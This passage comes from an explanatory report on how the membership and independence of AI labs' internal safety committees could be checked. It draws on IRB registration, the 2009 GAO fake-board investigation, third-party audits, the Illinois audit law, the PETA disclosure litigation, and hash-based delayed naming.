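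| Model B: 4 votes to block, 1 against. One member sat out because of a conflict of interest. The committee blocked the release. | A block that the lab later denies or describes as a routine delay |
| Reason for blocking Model B: protections against misuse in biology failed a test. Details withheld for security. | A lab that assures customers the model had no known problems |
| Model C: 2 votes to block, 2 against, 1 abstention. The release went ahead. | A release that lacked majority support |
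| The chief executive overrode the block on Model B on 18 September. The directors received the written reasons on 21 September. | An override that the directors heard about too late |
| Members made five requests for information. Staff answered three. | Management that withholds what the committee needs |
| One member considers this record incomplete. | A summary that management may have softened |

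Outsiders have to take the lab's word for most of these lines, but they can check a few. If the lab launched five models that quarter, the first line is false. If Model B went on sale on 19 September, the directors received the reasons two days after the launch. A journalist could ask any director to confirm the date.

Readers can also infer that at least three employees voted to block Model B, because four of the five voters wanted to block it and only one external member was at the meeting. The chief executive then overrode the block. These employees' votes are better evidence of independence than the number of external seats.

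The record gives only the total votes because, if the lab split them by type of member, anyone inside it who knew which external member had attended would also know how that person voted.

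## How membership can be confirmed without publishing names

Even if every vote in the example committee's sample record is accurate, the record would mean little if the one "external member" who attended was a consultant to the lab. Someone outside the lab has to see the names to rule that out.

A regulator can hold the list of members, or an independent auditor can check it and publish a finding. A lab can also publish facts about its members as a group, although readers have to take the lab's word for them unless an auditor checks them too.

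### A list held by a regulator

A confidential list works only if a law or an agreement requires the lab to give officials the names, jobs and company ties of the body's members, and to report every change. Officials then contact the members, check the ties and announce whether the body meets its composition rule. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require labs to file such a list.

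American research ethics committees (IRBs) must register if they review research funded by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). eCFR's *Registration of Institutional Review Boards* (2009) requires an institution to submit contact details for a senior official, a contact person and the board's chair, along with rough numbers of studies and staff. The chair is the only member whose name the rule requires. HHS's registration form also requires a full roster from any board that an institution has designated to oversee its federally funded research. The roster lists each member's name, degrees and field, and whether they have ties to the institution.

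The institution fills in the form online, and the registration lasts three years from the date an HHS office accepts it. The institution must report a new chair or contact person within 90 days, but the rule sets no such deadline for other members. A board could therefore lose its only outsider a month after registering, and the government's list could stay wrong for almost three years. HHS's *IRB Registration Process FAQs* says that registration is not accreditation and doesn't mean that a board is competent or follows the rules.

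Labs could borrow the definition of "affiliated" from the same guidance. HHS counts part-time employees, members of the institution's governing board, and paid or unpaid consultants as affiliated with the institution. A fee for serving on the IRB doesn't make someone affiliated. A consultant to the lab could fill one of the example committee's external seats, but would count as affiliated under the HHS definition.

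### The board that didn't exist

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that its staff had registered a fictitious institutional review board with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told a House subcommittee that the board had phony officials and a mailbox for an address. The investigators used an online form and spoke to no one at HHS, which gave the board a number and listed it in a public directory.

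The investigators then advertised the board as "HHS approved" and promised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent them its plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others asked about the service. The investigators turned down the work and destroyed the documents.

Next they invented a medical device company and named the fictitious board as its ethics reviewer. HHS approved the company's "assurance", a declaration that it would follow the federal rules, even though the law required HHS to consider whether the board was adequate.

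Coast, a real board, unanimously approved the investigators' fake surgical gel study after asking for a consent form in simpler language. It accepted a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the product, which a search of the FDA's database would have exposed. Two other boards rejected the study, and a member of one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", but even they didn't question the invented researcher's CV or forged medical licence.

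ProPublica reported that Coast said afterwards it had trusted in "the professional credentials of the distinguished men and women" on its board. Confirming its members' names and qualifications would therefore not have revealed how carelessly they reviewed the study.

### What an unchecked list is worth

HHS officials told the investigators that they received about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and had three employees to review them. That left each employee less than an hour per form. The employees checked that the forms were complete but not that the information was true. Officials said further checks wouldn't be worthwhile even with more resources, because they expected to catch false information when an applicant later sought funding.

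Inspections were also too rare to make up for this. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that two agencies oversaw about 2,300 boards in the United States. The HHS office that keeps the register aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. At that rate, the agencies would need about 17 years to reach every board, even if they never visited the same one twice. The FDA later calculated that visiting each board every five years would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times its current number.

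GAO made four recommendations, and three were still open after the agencies' updates of December 2025. HHS blamed this partly on staff cuts. The fourth recommendation was about measuring whether boards protect people. GAO closed it because HHS had consulted experts, though the department hadn't adopted any new measure. One method GAO had suggested was the mock study, which its own investigators had used in 2009.

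On these figures, a board has about a 6% chance of being inspected in any year. The lab in the earlier calculation saves $300,000 by inventing three external experts and risks a $1 million fine. Its expected fine would be only about $60,000, so it would still gain about $240,000 on average.

A list that no one checks can also mislead people. One of the boards that rejected the fake study told investigators that the HHS assurance number on the invented company's website had made it look credible. A lab that could write "our committee is registered with the government" might gain the same unearned trust.

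Even so, once a lab has filed a list, it can't easily produce a more impressive set of names if a court later asks who sat on the committee. Checking AI labs' lists would also take far less work than checking those of IRBs. Six labs with nine committee members each would have 54 in total, and one official could phone them all in a week.

### What an auditor would test on the example committee

An auditor and the lab first agree on which published claims to test and which dates to cover. The auditor then examines the records, speaks to members in private, and publishes a finding without names. The table shows what this could involve for the example committee.

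| Claim | What the auditor examines | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nine members | Appointment letters, and a private conversation with each member | A member who never agreed to serve |
| At least three are external | Payroll, payments to contractors and suppliers, and members' conflict declarations | A consulting fee that a member didn't declare |
| Five make a quorum | Attendance in the minutes, compared with calendars and video-call records | A member recorded as present who never joined the call |
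| The committee can block a release | Committee decisions, compared with launch dates | A blocked model that went on sale without an override |
| The chief executive gives written reasons for an override | The reasons and their date | Reasons written after the launch |
| The directors receive a copy | Papers sent to the board | A finding that never reached the directors |
| The committee meets every quarter and keeps minutes | Dates of the original files and their later edits | Four sets of minutes created in the same week |

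The auditor should choose which decisions to examine from a list of releases rather than from the committee's minutes, because the minutes won't include a model that the committee never considered. If the committee never reviewed three of twelve releases, a random sample of four would include at least one of them about 75% of the time. With so few releases, it makes sense to check all twelve. The list should come from technical records of when people began using each model, so that it includes small trials such as Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.

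An audit of a composition rule also needs to cover a period rather than a single date. Otherwise, a lab could appoint its third external member on 30 December and pass the audit on 31 December. SOC 2, a common type of report on technology companies' security controls, comes in both forms. A Type 1 report covers a single date, while a Type 2 report covers how the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

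The auditor of the example committee might publish this hypothetical finding: "We spoke to all nine members. The committee had at least three external members on 338 days of the year. One of those external members also received a research grant from the lab. The committee considered eleven of the twelve releases at a valid meeting before launch." This finding would move several claims from stated to confirmed, but only for that year. It would also be more believable than a report of a perfect record, because it includes two failures.

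### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The lab normally chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), describes an experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

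A state could copy the scheme by assigning auditors to labs from an approved list and charging the labs a fee. Short of that, independent directors could choose the auditor for a fixed term of several years, and the lab could promise to announce any early dismissal.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI developers, has an appendix on the risks of having the audited company pay the auditor, and on the alternatives. It also sets out levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit justifies. For a safety body, a low level might mean that the auditor read a membership list supplied by the lab, and a high level might mean that the auditor interviewed the members and searched the payment records.

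International standards are less relevant to confirming membership. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible for what. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify organisations against that standard. But a lab could be certified without having any external members on its safety body.

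Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of December. Those auditors could check the membership of a company's internal safety body, if the company asks them to. Illinois will soon require an audit.

### The Illinois audit from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York have no such requirement. A company that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

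The auditor checks whether the company complied with the part of the act that covers safety frameworks. As in California, a company must follow its own framework, so if the framework included the example committee's rule, the auditor would have to consider whether the lab had followed it. A rule in a blog post is harder to bring within the audit, although the audit also covers the act's ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

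The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), auditors are likely to ask whether the people responsible for safety have enough authority and resources. It lists committee oversight as an example of a control. An auditor could ask whether anyone had ever ignored the committee, which is more useful to know than who its members are.

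Several limits could leave the public with little information about a safety body:

- The report has to describe only "material" deviations, and an auditor might decide that six weeks with two external members instead of three was immaterial.
- The act gives the auditor access to "materials" but doesn't mention interviews, which are the simplest way to find out whether a member really serves.
- The company may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, and may require the auditor to read them on its premises.
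- The company must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact the report for reasons such as trade secrets and security. Reporters can't use the state's freedom of information law to get the full version.

The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the act doesn't stop a company from hiring a more agreeable firm the next year. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. A lab that dismissed its auditor might therefore struggle to find another, which could strengthen the auditor's position.

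The report must list everyone who worked on the audit and carry the lead auditor's signature. Unless the company redacts those names, outsiders will know who checked the safety body but not who sits on it.

### How facts about a group can identify someone

A lab that publishes grouped facts has to work out how many people each combination of facts could describe, because facts that don't seem revealing individually can together identify someone. Suppose 2,000 experts could plausibly be an external member of the example committee, and the lab describes one such member as a biosecurity specialist who has worked in government and lives in Canada. If one in ten of the experts specialises in biosecurity, 200 remain. If one in 20 of those has worked in government, ten remain, and if one in ten of those lives in Canada, only one remains.

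The calculation assumes that the three attributes are independent, meaning that having one doesn't make another more or less likely. But biosecurity specialists may be unusually likely to have worked in government. If one in four of them had, 50 people would remain after the second fact and five after the third. The larger group would protect the member better, but a reporter could still phone all five people in a morning.

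Facts that apply to nearly everyone are much safer to publish. "None of our external members has worked for us in the past five years" might be true of 95% of the experts, which would leave 1,900 possible members. Many facts about independence apply this widely, so a lab can often publish what readers most need to know at little risk to its members. The table applies the same reasoning to other facts, with invented numbers.

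| Published fact | Experts it could describe, out of 2,000 | Is it safe to publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the board of directors can remove members | 2,000 | Yes, because it describes the rules and not the people |
| No external member has worked for the lab in five years | 1,900 | Yes |
| No external member earns more than a tenth of their income from the lab | 1,900 | Yes |
| The committee as a whole has experts in biology, computer security and AI | 200 or more in each field | Usually |
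| One external member receives a research grant from the lab | 40 | Only if outsiders can't look up who receives the grants |
| One external member used to run a national laboratory | 10 | No |

A lab should also avoid publishing a roster with only the names removed, because the remaining facts about each person could together identify them. The public roster of the IRB at UAMS (2022) includes each member's name, gender, degrees, expertise and any employment or other relationship with the institution. Someone who knew the field could probably recognise many of the members without the names.

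Updates can also reveal details about individual members. If a lab reports in June that two of its three external members have worked in government, and in July that one of the remaining two has, readers know that the person who left had worked in government. Reporting once a year makes this less likely, because several members may have changed between reports.

The lab can set a minimum number of people, such as 20, who must fit everything it has published about a member. An auditor could check the published facts and the count in confidence.

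### Evidence about harassment from animal research

A lab that fears for its members' safety can learn from the long dispute over animal research, in which opponents have sometimes gone to researchers' homes. American institutions that use live animals in federally funded research must have a committee to approve and monitor the work. The University of Washington's committee meets in public and streams its meetings online, but for years the university named only the chair and the lead veterinarian and identified the other members by their initials.

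A University of Washington committee identified its members by initials. *Sullivan v. The University of Washington* (2022), by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, explains that this prevented the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) from checking members' credentials and whether the committee was legally constituted. In June 2021 PETA requested records that would identify the members. The chair, Jane Sullivan, and unnamed members sued the university to keep the names secret.

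A federal district judge sided with the members in February 2022. Duane Morris' *PETA Open Records Case Takes an Interesting Turn* (2023) quotes the judge's finding that opponents had apparently picketed a researcher's home and had kidnapped some researchers' pets. The members won two more injunctions from the district court, but an appeals court overturned all three:

- In February 2023 it ruled that the right of free association didn't protect members' performance of their official duties.
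- That December it found that the two people suing couldn't benefit from an injunction. Sullivan's name was already public, and the other member hadn't shown that theirs was still secret.
- In December 2024, after a new suit, it ruled that names and occupations are not "highly sensitive personal information", as Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit sides with PETA* reported.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington then refused another injunction in April 2025. Its decision is useful beyond this dispute because the judge could examine what happened after an earlier disclosure. According to the court's *Order re* (2025), the university had given PETA the committee members' names and email addresses in March 2021, and that list had been public since August 2022.

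Almost all of those members were still serving. The university had also appointed about 20 new members since March 2021, on a committee of some 34 to 40 members and alternates. It had cancelled one meeting, in December 2024, after a message that the committee's leaders found "menacing", but the sender had used a public office address. Sullivan, who had been publicly known throughout, said this message was the first to frighten her. The members also pointed to three scientists who had been harassed, but those scientists had publicly promoted their animal research and none sat on the committee.

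The court found no evidence that naming the members had led to harassment, even though some opponents of animal research had used frightening tactics. This doesn't prove that naming members is safe. The members had to show that harm was likely, and they may have failed only because they had few incidents to report. Many of the 20 new members also joined while court orders were keeping names secret, so they may have expected to stay anonymous.

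In May 2025, the members asked the court to dismiss their suit, according to LegalReader's *Victory for Public Disclosure! UW Animal Oversight Committee Accepts Defeat* (2025). In August, PETA's *Victory! University of Washington Animal Oversight Committee to Reveal Members’ Full Names* (2025) announced that full names would appear in appointment letters, at meetings and in minutes. PETA attributed this to the state attorney general's office.

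The judge who granted the first injunction in 2022 had reasoned that federal regulation was enough to ensure that the committee had qualified members. But federal policy lets institutions replace most members' names with numbers in what they send to the office that oversees animal research. Officials who receive only numbers can't contact the members. If a lab and a regulator agreed on a confidential list, it would need to include names.

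The rulings don't require AI labs to name anyone, because the case depended on a public records law that applies to a state university but not a private company. Biosafety committees may provide more evidence about harassment, now that the National Institutes of Health publishes their members' names. Researchers could compare threats against members before and after the names appeared, but nobody seems to have published this yet.

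### Names that come out later

Some medical committees keep their members' names confidential for a time. In many large drug trials, a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians examines the results while the trial is running. The company and the doctors treating the patients usually don't know who is receiving the drug, but the committee can find out. It can recommend stopping the trial early if the drug is harming people, or if it works so well that withholding it would be wrong.

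Companies may keep the names of the people on a clinical trial's monitoring committee confidential until the trial ends, and medical journals often print them with the results. In 2020, the US government didn't publish the names of the committee members who monitored trials of several COVID-19 vaccines, although the name of the chair, Richard Whitley, became public.

Keeping the names of a drug trial's safety committee confidential makes it harder for investors and others who want early results to find the members, but it doesn't protect against a member who sells their time. Sidney Gilman, a neurologist, chaired the safety committee for a trial of an Alzheimer's drug while working as a paid consultant to investors. In 2008 he passed confidential results to Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at a hedge fund, which made profits and avoided losses worth about $275 million. An auditor who looked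 only at the drug companies' payments to Gilman would have missed the conflict. The auditor of a lab's safety body should also ask members who else pays them.

Unlike a drug trial, a lab's safety body may continue for as long as the lab does, so the lab would have to choose a date for naming everyone who took part in a decision, such as one year after each release. Outsiders could then look for ties to management, and members would know during the review that their names would become public. This would still work poorly for members who handle security-sensitive findings, because spies might be just as interested in them a year later.

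The lab could also prove that it hadn't changed the list while outsiders waited. It would put the names in a file with a long random string of characters and run the file through a hash function, a calculation that produces a short code. Changing even one letter of the file would give a different code. The lab would publish the code immediately and the file a year later, when anyone could repeat the calculation and see whether the codes matched. The random string would stop people from working out the names early by trying likely lists until one produced the published code.

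A matching code would show only that the list was a year old. The lab could still have listed nine distinguished people who had never attended a meeting, but once it published the names, a reporter could ask them whether they had.
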